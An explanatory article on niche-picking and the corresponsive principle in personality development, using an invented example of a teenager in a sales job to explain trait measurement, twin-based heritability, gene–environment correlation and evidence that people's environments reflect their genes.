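# Niche-picking and the corresponsive principle in personality development

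## Traits, change and heritability

Niche-picking is the tendency of people to choose surroundings that suit their traits, or to reshape the surroundings they already have. Psychologists who study personality development suspect that these surroundings in turn strengthen the traits that led people into them, an idea they call the corresponsive principle. If both ideas are right, personality and circumstances reinforce each other, and early differences between people might last for decades or even grow.

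Maya, an invented example, illustrates how a trait can lead someone into a job that strengthens it. At 17 she is more outgoing than most of her classmates. She applies for a job selling phones, partly because she thinks she would enjoy talking to strangers all day, and the manager picks her over a quieter applicant. The shop pays commission, so being friendly earns her money, and after a few years she strikes up conversations without thinking about it, even outside work. At 27 she is more outgoing than she was at 17 and wants to run a sales team.

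Maya's story contains two claims. One is a selection effect, in which a trait she already had made a certain experience more likely. The other is a socialization effect, in which the experience changed the trait. Either could be true without the other. Shops might hire outgoing teenagers whose personalities then stay the same, or a sales job might make anyone more outgoing, whatever their reason for taking it. Maya might also have become more outgoing in any job, just by growing up.

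### How questionnaires measure traits

A trait is a fairly lasting pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour on which people differ. Most researchers group traits under five broad headings, called the Big Five. *Personality Stability* (Donnellan, 2019) describes them with everyday adjectives: extraversion (outgoing, assertive), agreeableness (kind, trusting), conscientiousness (hard-working, self-controlled), neuroticism (anxious, moody) and openness (curious, inventive). Researchers usually measure traits with a questionnaire. People rate how well short statements describe them, or a parent rates a child, and the researcher combines the answers into one score per trait.

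Some long-running studies use the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire (MPQ) instead. Its brief form, which the brain-imaging study *Higher Adolescent Body Mass Index* used, has 155 true/false questions. Hopwood, Donnellan and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic and environmental influences on personality trait stability and growth*, gave a 198-item version to twins in Minnesota at about 17, 24 and 29, and analysed four broad scales:

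- Negative emotionality is proneness to distress, and corresponds roughly to neuroticism.
- Agentic positive emotionality covers social influence and ambition, and is nearest to extraversion.
- Communal positive emotionality covers closeness to other people, and is nearest to agreeableness.
- Constraint is the capacity to control impulses and plan ahead.

### Correlations and reliability

Nearly all the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1 and is easiest to interpret in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically are from the average. If two measures correlate at 0.3, people who are one standard deviation above average on one are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the other.

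Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recommend making a correlation more concrete by expressing it as counts of people. For example, if there are 100 outgoing and 100 reserved teenagers, and half of the 200 end up in sociable jobs, a correlation of zero means that 50 from each group get those jobs. With a correlation of 0.1, 55 outgoing and 45 reserved teenagers get them. The split is 65 to 35 at 0.3 and 75 to 25 at 0.5.

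An old convention calls a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Funder and Ozer think these labels are meaningless without something to compare against. Height and weight correlate at 0.44 among American adults, and taking antihistamines correlates with relief from sneezing at 0.11. The average published effect in personality research is about 0.21, and even that is probably too high, because journals prefer striking results. Funder and Ozer would call 0.3 large, and they suspect that anything of 0.4 or more is an overestimate. A correlation of 0.1 does little to help predict one teenager's next job, but its effects can add up over many occasions.

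Reliability is how far a score is free of measurement error. Researchers estimate it by checking whether answers to a scale's questions agree with one another, or by retesting the same people after a short gap. For the four MPQ scales, Hopwood and colleagues report 0.88 to 0.92 for agreement between questions and 0.89 for short-term retests. A reliability of 0.89 means that about 11% of the variation in scores is measurement error. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, one person's score has to move by roughly nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Children are harder to measure. *Kids Becoming Less Alike*, a study of Texas twins by Mõttus, Briley and colleagues (2019), found reliabilities of only 0.70 to 0.80 for the children's self-ratings, which correlated with their parents' ratings at just 0.30 to 0.44.

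Random measurement error usually weakens correlations, sometimes substantially. In *Theoretical Concepts in the Genetics of Personality Development*, Tucker-Drob and Briley (2017) compare two meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) of how well people's trait scores predict their scores some years later. By age 30, the correlation was about 0.65 in one and about 0.90 in the other, which had corrected for measurement error.

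### Average, order and spread

"Personality change" can mean a change in the average, in people's rank order or in the spread of scores. The invented extraversion scores below are for Maya and three classmates at 17 and in three possible futures.

| | Age 17 | Age 27: average changes | Age 27: order changes | Age 27: spread changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 44 | 50 | 52 | 38 |
| Tom | 48 | 54 | 44 | 46 |
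| Ravi | 52 | 58 | 56 | 54 |
| Maya | 56 | 62 | 48 | 62 |
| Average | 50 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| Gap from top to bottom | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Correlation with age 17 | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Maya reaches 62 in two of these futures, so her score alone can't tell us which one happened. In one, everyone has gained six points, and she is no more unusual than before. In the other, she has moved further from the rest of the group, and Ines's score has fallen.

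A loop between person and environment could keep a trait difference from fading, which is maintenance, or make it larger, which is amplification. Amplification increases the spread of scores, so neither Maya becoming more outgoing nor a high correlation between her year group's early and late scores is enough to establish it. Psychologists use that correlation to measure rank-order stability, how far people keep their positions relative to one another, and it is 1 whether the gaps between people stay the same or all double. Mõttus and colleagues point out that researchers commonly rescale scores to the norms for each age, which removes any growth in spread.

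In real data, the three kinds of change do not always occur together. Among the Minnesota twins, average negative emotionality fell sharply between ages 17 and 29, from 50 to 41. The correlation between scores at the two ages was 0.49, so the twins' rank order also changed considerably. But the standard deviation barely changed, from 10.00 to 10.05, so the twins differed from one another about as much at 29 as they had at 17.

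Average trait levels and the stability of people's rank order change with age in fairly well-known ways. Adults tend to become more emotionally stable and conscientious, but early adolescents can show the opposite pattern. Steinsbekk, Wichstrøm and von Soest (2025), in *Personality From Age 10 to 16 years*, followed 805 Norwegian children and found that conscientiousness and agreeableness declined from age 12. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis with stability data on 178,503 people, shows that rank order becomes more stable through childhood and adolescence, with little further gain after 25.

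Researchers have studied spread much less, and have found that it grows early in life. In the Texas sample, the variance of self-reported extraversion (the standard deviation squared) was 74% higher at 18 than at 8. The variance of agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism was 17 to 30% higher, while that of openness was 2% lower. Parents' ratings showed increases of 21 to 46% on all five traits. These figures mostly compare older children with younger ones, but *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, which retested the same Spanish adolescents at 12 and 15, also found more spread at the later age. Their average extraversion hardly changed, while its standard deviation rose from 11.2 to 13.1. The growth doesn't seem to continue. Mõttus, Soto and Slobodskaya (2017), in *Are all kids alike?*, found that it levels off in early adolescence, and an earlier comparison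 of adult age groups in Estonia, the Czech Republic and Russia found no systematic differences in spread.

People do not visibly grow apart in personality during the years when they gain the most control over their surroundings. This is evidence against strong amplification in adults, but it is not decisive, because pressure to behave like a responsible adult could be making people more alike while the feedback loop between traits and environments makes them more different. Growing differences would not prove amplification either, since chance can produce them without a feedback loop. Mõttus and colleagues describe an experiment in which genetically identical mice sharing one large enclosure came to differ from one another, and another in which genetically identical fish came to differ at about the same rate whether they lived alone or with others.

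### Twins and heritability

If the traits that steer people into environments are partly genetic, the loop starts before any experience. Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how "biological" a characteristic is. For example, genes build arms, but the essay *Heritability* observes that the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because most of the few people without two lost one by accident.

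Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If A is the share of the differences in a trait due to genes, C the share due to the common home, and E the share due to everything else, then identical twins should correlate at A + C and fraternal twins at ½A + C. The difference between these correlations is ½A, so doubling it gives the heritability.

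Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on extraversion and fraternal twins at 0.25. Doubling the difference gives an A of 0.40, or a heritability of 40%. That leaves 0.05 for the shared home and 0.55 for E. Using a fuller version of this model, Hopwood and colleagues estimated the heritability of the four MPQ scales at 33 to 56% and E at 42 to 61%, and found no significant effect of the shared home. E is usually called the "non-shared environment", which is a little misleading because *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* also lists random biological events and measurement error under it. With a reliability of 0.89, around 11 percentage points of E would be measurement error.

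The formula sometimes gives impossible results. In the Texas study, identical twins correlated at 0.27 to 0.51, but fraternal twins only at −0.15 to 0.12. With correlations of 0.40 and 0.10, the formula puts heritability at 60%, which is more than the identical twins' total resemblance, and the effect of a shared home at minus 20%. A likely reason is that some genes matter in combination. Fraternal twins share half their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs, so they don't share most of these effects. This would also explain why estimates depend on the method. *The genetics of neuroticism* cites a meta-analysis that found an average of 47% in twin studies and 22% in family and adoption studies. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* reports that the same meta-analysis found about 40% when it pooled the methods, and also gives an estimate of about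 18% from measured DNA variants. About 40% is a fair working estimate from studies of twins and relatives, though the second digit isn't reliable.

Twin estimates also assume that identical twins aren't treated more alike just because people know they are identical. Researchers have tested this with parents who were wrong about whether their twins were identical or fraternal, and the assumption held up reasonably well.

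The assumption that genes and environments vary independently matters more here, and niche-picking violates it. If Maya's genes made her outgoing, and being outgoing got her the job, then an identical twin would probably have had a similar job and been affected in the same way. The twin method counts that effect as part of A, the genetic component. The sociologist Christopher Jencks illustrated the general point with an imaginary society that starves and bullies red-haired children, where genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ. High heritability is therefore not evidence against environmental effects.

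Tucker-Drob and Briley report that heritability falls with age, from about 70% in early childhood to 50% in late adolescence and 35% in late adulthood. One might expect it to rise instead, as people accumulate experiences that match their genes. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because the early figures rest on parents' ratings, which may exaggerate the differences between siblings. Heritability is also a ratio, so it can fall while genetic differences hold steady and other differences grow. Still, Tucker-Drob and Briley take the trend as a sign that selecting environments may largely maintain genetic influence without strengthening it.

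### Holding the earlier score constant

People in sociable jobs were more outgoing to begin with, so finding that they are more outgoing than others isn't enough to show that the job changed them. To test for this socialization effect, researchers use a regression coefficient that holds the earlier trait score constant, which amounts to comparing people who started with the same score.

In a hypothetical example, extraversion at 17 correlates at 0.60 with extraversion at 27 and at 0.30 with how sociable a person's first job is, and the job correlates at 0.25 with extraversion at 27. Even if the job had no effect, selection and the persistence of extraversion would produce a correlation of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. Dividing the remaining 0.07 by 1 − 0.30², to allow for the overlap between the job and earlier extraversion, gives a coefficient of about 0.08. Among people equally extraverted at 17,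 those whose jobs were one standard deviation more sociable would therefore be about 0.08 standard deviations more extraverted at 27, which is less than one point on the MPQ's scale.

Cross-lagged coefficients are nearly always small, and the usual benchmarks for correlations don't suit them. In *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects*, Orth, Meier and colleagues (2022) collected 1,028 of these coefficients from four fields of psychology and suggested calling 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large. They suggested the same benchmarks for a newer kind of model, used to test whether people change after experiencing more of something than is usual for them.

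Small coefficients can also easily arise by accident. If the observed correlations are still 0.60 and 0.30, as in the example, but the job has no effect and the extraversion scores have a reliability of 0.80, the regression still yields a coefficient of about 0.05. A noisy score at 17 misses some of the outgoingness that led people into their jobs, and the job serves as a proxy for the missing part. Statistical models that separate the trait from measurement error can correct for this, but not for an unmeasured cause, such as an aunt in the phone business who got Maya the interview and had spent years teaching her to talk to strangers.

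## How people choose and shape their environments

In *How People Make Their Own Environments*, the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney (1983) proposed a theory of development in which genetic differences lead people into different experiences, and those experiences help to make people different from one another. They called choosing environments that suit oneself "niche-picking". Maya did this when she took the sales job partly because it suited her.

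Scarr and McCartney adapted the idea from a 1977 paper by Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin, who were studying what happens to estimates of heritability if genes and environments don't vary independently. Plomin (2014), in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*, recalls that the 1977 paper distinguished passive, reactive and active links between genes and environments. Scarr and McCartney renamed the reactive kind "evocative" and added a claim about how the balance among the three kinds shifts as children grow up.

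### Passive, evocative and active links

A gene–environment correlation exists when people with different genes live in systematically different environments. In the passive kind, parents supply both the genes and the environment. If Maya's parents are sociable, she may inherit some of their sociability and also grow up in a house full of visitors she did nothing to attract. The evocative kind comes from the way others respond to a person. In the active kind, called niche-picking, people seek out or create surroundings that suit them.

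All three can affect the same child. *How heritability misleads about race* (Block, 1995) gives the example of musical talent. Musical parents may pass on genes for talent and also pay for lessons (passive), a school may offer talented pupils extra classes (evocative), and a talented child may practise tunes in her head (active). Children with a genetic advantage therefore tend to get a better musical environment, which pushes people towards the extremes.

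If a trait score is the sum of a genetic part G and an environmental part E, its variance is Var(G) + Var(E) + 2Cov(G, E), where the last term is zero if the two parts are uncorrelated. Suppose the genetic variance is 40 and the environmental variance is 60. A correlation of 0.2 between the parts adds 2 × 0.2 × √(40 × 60), or about 20, which raises the total variance from 100 to about 120 and the standard deviation by about 9%. A negative correlation reduces the variance. For example, if teachers give the shyest pupils the most practice at speaking in class, the differences between pupils shrink.

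Scarr and McCartney predicted that the passive kind would weaken between infancy and adolescence while the active kind grew stronger. A baby can choose what to look at but not whom to spend time with, whereas a teenager can join a club, drop a friend or look for a job. Scarr and McCartney expected the evocative kind to continue throughout life because people never stop responding to one another's looks and manner.

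Scarr and McCartney used this idea to explain some puzzling results from twin and adoption studies. Adopted siblings grow less alike between infancy and adolescence, even though they have spent more years in the same home. Scarr and McCartney proposed that the siblings pursue different things as they gain more freedom to choose. They also proposed that identical twins raised apart are surprisingly similar because they made similar choices and drew similar responses from other people.

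Other explanations fit some of the same results. Block notes that the heritability of IQ could rise with age because adults in an industrial society live in more uniform surroundings than small children do, so genes account for more of the remaining differences. For personality, Tucker-Drob and Briley report the opposite trend, with heritability falling from childhood to old age. The age trend in heritability therefore can't support Scarr and McCartney's theory for personality as it seemed to for intelligence. It doesn't refute the theory either, because their prediction was about how far genes steer experience, and testing that directly requires measuring people's environments.

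Niche-picking doesn't depend on Scarr and McCartney's much broader claim that "genes drive experience". Even if Maya is outgoing mainly because of her aunt's coaching, she can still choose a job to match. If the heritability of extraversion is 40%, the correlation between genes and extraversion is √0.40, or about 0.63. If extraversion correlates at 0.30 with having a sociable job, and genes affect the job in no other way, then genes and job correlate at only 0.63 × 0.30, or about 0.19. So people's traits can influence their choice of environment quite strongly while the resulting gene–environment correlation stays modest.

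### The steps of niche-picking

Plomin describes people as selecting, modifying and creating their experiences. Other people also influence every stage of this process.

| Step | Maya's part | Other people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She chats to the shop's staff and hears about a vacancy | The shop advertises, or tells only friends of the staff |
| Preferring | She likes the idea of talking to strangers all day | Her parents praise the job or sneer at it |
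| Entering | She applies | The manager picks her over a quieter applicant |
| Altering | She swaps stockroom shifts for time on the shop floor | The manager sends her the most talkative customers |
| Leaving | She stays because she enjoys the work | The manager dismisses people who sell too little |

People in the same surroundings can diverge because they notice and prefer different things. As a graduate student in Texas, Plomin took a compulsory course that introduced behavioural genetics. It made him want to work in the field, but none of the 40 other students on the course did. Loehlin compared acquiring social attitudes to eating in a cafeteria, where the culture sets the menu but a person's genes may influence what they put on their tray. As people get older, they can also choose their surroundings.

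Entering an environment usually takes two decisions, one by the person and one by whoever admits them. Maya's application was niche-picking, but the manager's preference for her was recruitment, which is evocative. Plomin makes the same distinction for schools. The link is active when families choose a school that suits a child's abilities and interests, and reactive (another term for evocative) when a school selects children by an entrance exam. "Active" and "evocative" therefore describe single steps better than whole life stories. The two can't be distinguished in a study that records only which people end up in which jobs.

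People also choose their environments by leaving some of them, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a chain of phone shops hires 100 outgoing and 100 reserved teenagers by lottery, and within a year 10 of the outgoing ones and 40 of the reserved ones have left. The remaining staff are 60% outgoing, although nobody chose the job or got it because of personality. If the 40 quit because they disliked the work, they were niche-picking. If the manager dismissed them for being too quiet, it isn't niche-picking, because someone else did the sorting. Many departures are a mix of the two, as when someone resigns from a team that has made her feel unwelcome.

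### Why people seek some experiences

Scarr and McCartney's theory does not explain why people pick one niche over another. The psychologist Keith Hayes had suggested an answer in 1962, which Bouchard and Johnson (2020) set out and extend in *Keith Hayes' Experience-Producing Drives*. Hayes was trying to explain intelligence, which he took to be only a store of learned facts and skills. He argued that what people inherit is a set of inclinations to do things from which they happen to learn, and he called these inclinations experience-producing drives.

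Hayes used "drive" to mean a tendency to do something whether or not the person lacks anything, unlike hunger, which a meal removes. He stated that a drive need not involve pleasure or the expectation of a reward. Drives can also make people avoid things, and strong avoidance limits what they learn. Hayes thought some drives appear at a useful age and fade once the learning is in place.

Bouchard and Johnson apply the idea to personality, interests, values and attitudes. In their account, genes influence what people notice and how they interpret it. These habits of attention shape preferences, which lead to practice, and practice builds the skills and routines that amount to a niche. They add that the niche reinforces the original inclinations, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

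The same drive can lead people into very different occupations. Someone with a strong urge to make things might become a carpenter, an engineer, a fashion designer or a chef, depending partly on what their society encourages in men and women. This makes the theory hard to test with job titles alone.

Bouchard tried to identify the drives in 2016. He took 58 questionnaire scales covering personality, interests, attitudes, work motives and values, and used factor analysis to group those on which people tend to score alike. He found 12 groups. One reflected general mental-health problems, and he and Johnson matched the other 11 with possible drives. Maya would presumably score high on the ones they label "belongingness" and "power". But the analysis shows only which preferences go together. It can't show that a drive came before the experiences, and inferring a drive for company from the fact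 that someone seeks company risks being circular.

A study of children in Mauritius avoids some of this problem because it measured behaviour early. Three-year-olds who explored more and were more sociable scored higher on intelligence tests at 11, with a correlation of 0.25. Early IQ predicted later IQ only slightly better, at 0.30. This fits Hayes's idea that curious children give themselves a richer education, although brighter toddlers may simply explore more. Because the outcome was intelligence, the study provides little evidence about whether drives shape personality.

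Bouchard and Johnson call the idea a "metatheory", a set of concepts for generating theories. Hayes also applied the idea to machines. He observed that they lack such drives, which restricts what they explore, but thought a designer could give a machine a motive to read some tapes thoroughly and skim others.

### Hard cases

A school coach invites a tall girl who has never thought about basketball to join the team. Height is highly heritable, so her genes have affected her surroundings. This effect is evocative because the coach did the choosing. If she finds that she likes the game and joins a second team, that is niche-picking. Basketball may make her more skilled or competitive, but it can't make her taller, so playing doesn't strengthen the characteristic for which the coach picked her.

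The mistreated red-haired children in Jencks's imaginary society are further from niche-picking, because the link between their genes and their environment is evocative and they have chosen nothing. If a red-haired child eventually avoids places where people hurt her, she is choosing, but only among options that other people have already made worse. *Heritability* quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who notes that anyone who finds hair colour too trivial an example can substitute skin colour.

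Block calls the genes' effect on hair colour direct and their effect on the children's IQ indirect. As with Maya's job, twin studies normally count the indirect effect as genetic. Block suspects that researchers would exclude an effect this unfair if they found it, but still count subtler ones.

The geneticist R. C. Roberts argued in 1967 that it matters "not one whit" whether genes work through the outside world or through the cell's own machinery. Loehlin replied in a 1977 paper that it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to intervene. If red-haired children had low test scores because adults mistreated them, their scores would recover once the mistreatment stopped, and dyeing their hair might also help.

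Suppose Ines, the most reserved of Maya's classmates, takes the same sales job because she needs the money. She hasn't picked a niche that suits her low extraversion. Her choice may reflect another trait, such as ambition, or no trait at all if the shop was the only place hiring. She might still take the later steps by volunteering for the stockroom, answering customers' emails and leaving as soon as she can afford to. Cases like hers help researchers find out whether a job changes people it doesn't suit.

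### Interaction and niche construction

Plomin distinguishes gene–environment correlation, which concerns the environments people meet, from gene–environment interaction, which concerns how they respond to them. Suppose 100 of 200 teenagers have genes that favour being outgoing. If 65 of those 100 get sales jobs and only 35 of the others do, that is a correlation. If a year of selling raises extraversion scores by four points among those with the genes but has no effect on the others' scores, that is an interaction, and it could happen even if the jobs had been assigned at random.

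Scarr and McCartney held that a person's genes determine both which environments the person experiences and what effects those environments have, and they did not fully separate the two influences. In one of their examples, a toddler who has realised that things have names begins demanding the name of everything, and so gets much more out of the same talkative parents. The example illustrates well how an environment's meaning can change, but it describes one child maturing and doesn't show that children with different genes seek different things.

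Distinguishing the cause of an exposure from its effect also matters. Rutter (1997) notes in *Nature–Nurture Integration* that personality is among the reasons people smoke but has nothing to do with how smoke causes cancer. Similarly, Maya's genes may have helped her get the job, but any change the job then makes in her is still an effect of the job.

Biologists use the similar term "niche construction" for an evolutionary process. Fogarty (2024), in *Niche Construction*, defines it as organisms modifying their surroundings, as in farming or nest-building, and so changing the natural selection that acts on them. A glossary from the University of St Andrews also includes migration and habitat selection, as "relocational" niche construction, so moving house can count too. These activities overlap with niche-picking, but niche-picking concerns the match between one person and her surroundings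 within her lifetime. If Maya moves to a lively city, that is niche-picking whether or not it affects evolution. Psychologists blur the distinction. Bouchard and Johnson, for example, use "niche construction" for people creating their own environments.

### When people have little choice

Many people have little choice over their environments. In a town with one large employer, outgoing and reserved residents may work in the same factory whatever they would have preferred, so their jobs are unrelated to their traits. Parents decide where children live and go to school, and so, as an article in Time points out, they largely determine which friends are available. Rutter attributes the hardships in people's lives to both societal forces and their own selection.

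Scarr and McCartney's claim that most differences between people come from genetically influenced experiences applied to people with "a rich array of opportunities", so their theory implies that niche-picking should be weaker where people have fewer opportunities to choose from. UC Santa Barbara's *Finding Your Niche* describes a related computer model in which people born with random personalities sort themselves into the niches that suit them. The researchers expect societies with more niches to have a greater variety of personalities.

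Poverty can weaken gene–environment correlation by removing options from everyone, while discrimination can strengthen it by tying people's treatment to an inherited characteristic, as in the red-haired society. A high correlation therefore does not show that people are free to choose. Heritability under present conditions also does not show what people would do with more options. The psychologists Urie Bronfenbrenner and Stephen Ceci argued in 1994 that it reflects only the genetic potential that people have been able to realise.

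A fiercer argument concerned how much parents matter. In her presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development, published in 1992, Scarr argued that environments within the normal range are "functionally equivalent", meaning that it makes little difference to how children turn out which ordinary family they grow up in. Diana Baumrind, known for her research on parenting styles, replied in 1993 that the average environment isn't good enough. She objected that Scarr hadn't properly defined "normal", that the details of how parents bring up children matter, and that parents who are told otherwise may take less responsibility.

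Scarr replied the same year and credited her critics with helping her clarify what she had and hadn't meant. She was blunter in a later interview with her collaborator Richard Weinberg. She said that people had asked her to suppress the address, and that the fear that it would immediately change social policy was "utter nonsense". She thought scientists had a duty to say what they believed.

She accepted that environments sometimes matter. In Bermuda, where the government worried that young children were falling behind, she and her colleagues found that the average child was doing fine. They steered help towards the 10 to 15% with serious problems at home and towards children with disabilities. They also found that the quality of childcare affected children's language and social development at the time, but follow-ups between the ages of five and nine showed no lasting effect. Brookings (2018)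 published a similar view of early education, in which most children develop normally above a "good-enough point" and further enrichment brings rapidly diminishing returns.

Much of the evidence for Scarr's position came from adopted siblings, whose IQs are almost uncorrelated by adulthood. Block and Rutter each show why this evidence is weaker than it seems. Adoption agencies rarely place children in the poorest or most troubled homes, so the studies say little about the environments most likely to do harm. Also, a low correlation means only that a shared home doesn't make children alike. If two parents fight constantly and blame one child for it, the fighting may affect that child badly and the other hardly at all. Maccoby (2000), in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, concluded that parents clearly influence children and that children's genes influence how parents treat them.

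Baumrind's objections are therefore strong against functional equivalence, but they largely don't apply to niche-picking. Maya could still choose a job that suits her even if parents matter a great deal. Functional equivalence is a problem for anyone who believes in a loop between personality and environment. If one normal environment is as good as another, a few years of selling phones should leave Maya about as outgoing as a few years in a library would have.

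Scarr told Weinberg that the environmental influences that matter are mostly idiosyncratic and differ even between children in one family, so large, easily listed events account for little. People may bring about some of these small influences themselves, for example by telling a joke that a customer likes. Traits and experiences could reinforce each other through thousands of such moments, but researchers who record only a person's occupation would miss most of them.

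## Evidence that people's environments reflect their genes

If people choose and shape their surroundings to suit traits that are partly genetic, identical twins should have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. Researchers test this by treating a measure of the environment as if it were a trait. Suppose they count how many new friends people made last year, and the counts correlate at 0.40 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 30%. Kendler and Baker (2007), in *Genetic influences on measures of the environment*, point out that heritability should be zero if influence ran only from environments to people.

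### Twin estimates for different environments

Kendler and Baker collected 55 studies of twins, adoptees and stepfamilies. Across 265 measures of the environment, the average heritability was 27%. For 35 kinds of measure that at least two studies had used, the separate averages ranged from 7% to 39%. Some of these averages are below.

| Environment | Average heritability |
|---|---|
| Life events that probably resulted from the person's own behaviour | 31% |
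| Life events outside the person's control | 17% |
| Divorce | 35% |
| Traumatic situations, including combat | 36% |
| Trauma that didn't involve assault | 7% |
| Support from relatives | 31% |
| Support from friends | 17% |
| Friends who break rules or use drugs | 21% |
| Satisfaction with one's marriage | 28% |
| Parents' warmth, as their children report it | 34–37% |
| Parents' control, as their children report it | 15–17% |

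The 17% heritability of events outside people's control is puzzling, because genes shouldn't affect bad luck. Some of these events may not be pure luck, and people with some personalities may be more likely to remember or report them. If such errors affect both kinds of event equally, the 14-point gap is a better guide to people's influence over their own lives than the 31%. All five studies behind the higher figure also contributed to the lower one, which makes the comparison fairer. But few studies reported margins of error, so Kendler and Baker couldn't work out how precise the gap is. They also warn that journals may have been more likely to publish high heritabilities than low ones.

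The figures for social support don't fit a simple theory of niche-picking. People choose their friends but not their relatives, yet support from relatives was more heritable than support from friends. These estimates come mainly from repeated interviews with one group of twins in Virginia, so they may not hold elsewhere. A friendship also depends on two people. In a study of Maya and her twin, the influence of a friend's genes would count as environmental, which is one reason Kendler and Baker think the heritability of relationships is modest.

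No single trait is likely to explain an average heritability of 27%. In the earlier example, extraversion had a heritability of 40% and correlated at 0.30 with having a sociable job. If genes influenced the job only through extraversion, the job's heritability would be 0.30² × 0.40, or under 4%. A figure of 27% requires either many traits with small effects or some error in the estimates.

However, most of the studies measured the environment only once, which probably makes the estimates too low for people's usual surroundings. One study interviewed twins twice, at least a year apart, about the past year's events. About 55% of the variation in events affecting the twins personally was specific to one occasion or due to error. The other 45% reflected a lasting tendency to have many or few such events, and this tendency was 65% heritable. That implies a heritability of about 29% (65% of 45%)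 for events reported at a single interview, which is close to the usual estimate. Social support showed a similar pattern over five years. This matters for the loop between person and environment because lasting surroundings have more time than a single bad year to change someone.

Kendler and Baker also found a little direct evidence for Scarr and McCartney's prediction that genes influence experience more as children gain freedom. In a study of male twins, genes influenced conflict, involvement and support between parents and sons more at 17 than at 11. This is weak evidence for niche-picking, though, because sons don't choose their parents.

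### Self-reports and observers

Most of these figures come from people describing their own lives. A gloomy person might recall more setbacks than a cheerful person who had an identical year. Genes that affect gloominess would then seem to affect how many setbacks people have.

Kendler and Baker checked this by comparing sources. The average heritability was 29% when people reported on themselves, 26% when someone who knew them did, and 14% when researchers watched them directly or on video. The small difference between the first two figures suggests that people aren't simply imagining their environments, although the informants were mostly relatives, who may share their biases. The lower figure for direct observation could mean that everyone else exaggerates, but Kendler and Baker think it is more likely due to the short observations, nearly all of which lasted only ten minutes and so gave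 a very noisy measure of family life.

How people perceive events probably accounts for part of the heritability of the events they report. *A multivariate genetic analysis of anxiety sensitivity* (2022), a study of adolescent twins, found that some of the genetic influence on the events they reported overlapped with genetic influence on their sensitivity to anxious feelings and to their surroundings, but a substantial part did not.

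Another problem with twin studies is that twins may follow each other. If Maya's identical twin joins the phone shop because Maya already works there, their matching jobs have little to do with what each would have chosen alone. Identical twins might do this more often than fraternal twins if they are closer, which would inflate estimates of the heritability of jobs. Studies of twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical can't rule this out, since the twins might be just as close whatever their parents believed.

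### Estimates from measured DNA

Plomin describes genome-wide complex trait analysis (GCTA), a method that doesn't require twins. It compares thousands of unrelated people on hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants. By chance, some pairs are very slightly more alike genetically than others. If those pairs also have slightly more similar lives, the method attributes some of the variation in people's lives to genes. GCTA doesn't capture rare variants or the effects of genes in combination, and its estimates are often about half those from twin studies.

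*Genetic and environmental determinants of stressful life events* (2019) applied GCTA to 9,618 people in Scotland and found that common genetic variants accounted for 8% of the variation in recent stressful events affecting them personally. A review, *The P-factor and its genomic and neural equivalents* (2021), reports that the heritability of recreation, education and socio-economic status is 40 to 50% when estimated from twins and 5 to 27% when estimated from DNA.

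Common genetic variants also explain little of the variation in personality, so these low figures don't show that genes matter less for environments. In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), Schwaba and colleagues identified 1,260 variants associated with personality, and Nature Asia reports that common variants account for only 7.4 to 10.6% of the variation in each trait. That is well below the older estimate of about 18% and close to the Scottish figure for life events.

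GCTA can also be applied to circumstances that twins share, such as their parents' income. Twin studies can't detect genetic influence on these circumstances because identical and fraternal twins share them equally, so they are counted as part of the shared home. Plomin and his colleagues used GCTA on 3,000 unrelated children and found that the children's DNA accounted for 18% of the variation in their parents' socio-economic status when the children were two, and 19% when they were seven. Since two-year-olds don't choose their parents' careers, the likely explanation is passive, meaning that genes that influenced the parents' education and work also passed to the children. A DNA-based heritability estimate can therefore be well above zero without any niche-picking.

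### Removing the passive kind

Adoption breaks the passive link because adoptive parents provide the child's home but not the child's genes. If the home environment correlates more strongly with children's development in biological families than in adoptive ones, shared genes probably explain the difference. Adoption studies can also detect evocation. In *Evocative effects of children's education-associated genetics on maternal parenting*, Austerberry, Zayats and colleagues (2025) cite one in which genetic influences on adopted children's intellect were associated with more positive parenting from their adoptive parents when the children were six and seven. But adoption studies are becoming harder to carry out, and their results can be misleading if agencies place children with families similar to their biological ones.

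A newer approach uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants on a trait. Children inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so a child's score can be higher or lower than the parents' scores predict. *The genetic lottery goes to school* (2025) explains that holding both parents' scores constant isolates this random part. The parents' genes and the home they created can't explain why one child has a higher score than another whose parents have the same scores. Comparing siblings also isolates the random part, because they have the same parents.

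Austerberry and colleagues used polygenic scores for education to study 83,627 Norwegian families, although only 19,884 had DNA from both parents and the child. With the parents' scores held constant, mothers of children who scored one standard deviation higher reported giving 0.03 standard deviations more help with letters and words at age five. The confidence interval, 0.004 to 0.05, barely excludes zero, and the child's score had no clear effect on positive parenting in general. The link with literacy teaching was undetectable when the analysis left out the parents' scores. Mothers with higher scores tended to have children with higher scores but reported slightly less of this teaching, and this passive link had masked the effect of the child's own genes.

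In some studies the link weakens or disappears. Zhou, Gidziela and colleagues (2024), in *Gene-environment correlation*, found that family environments helped explain the association between polygenic scores and school achievement mostly in comparisons between families, and much less in comparisons between siblings, which suggests a passive process. *Investigating the impact of early adversity on perceived support* (2026) found no direct association between polygenic scores and how much support 11-year-olds felt they got from parents or friends, although twin studies had found perceived support to be heritable.

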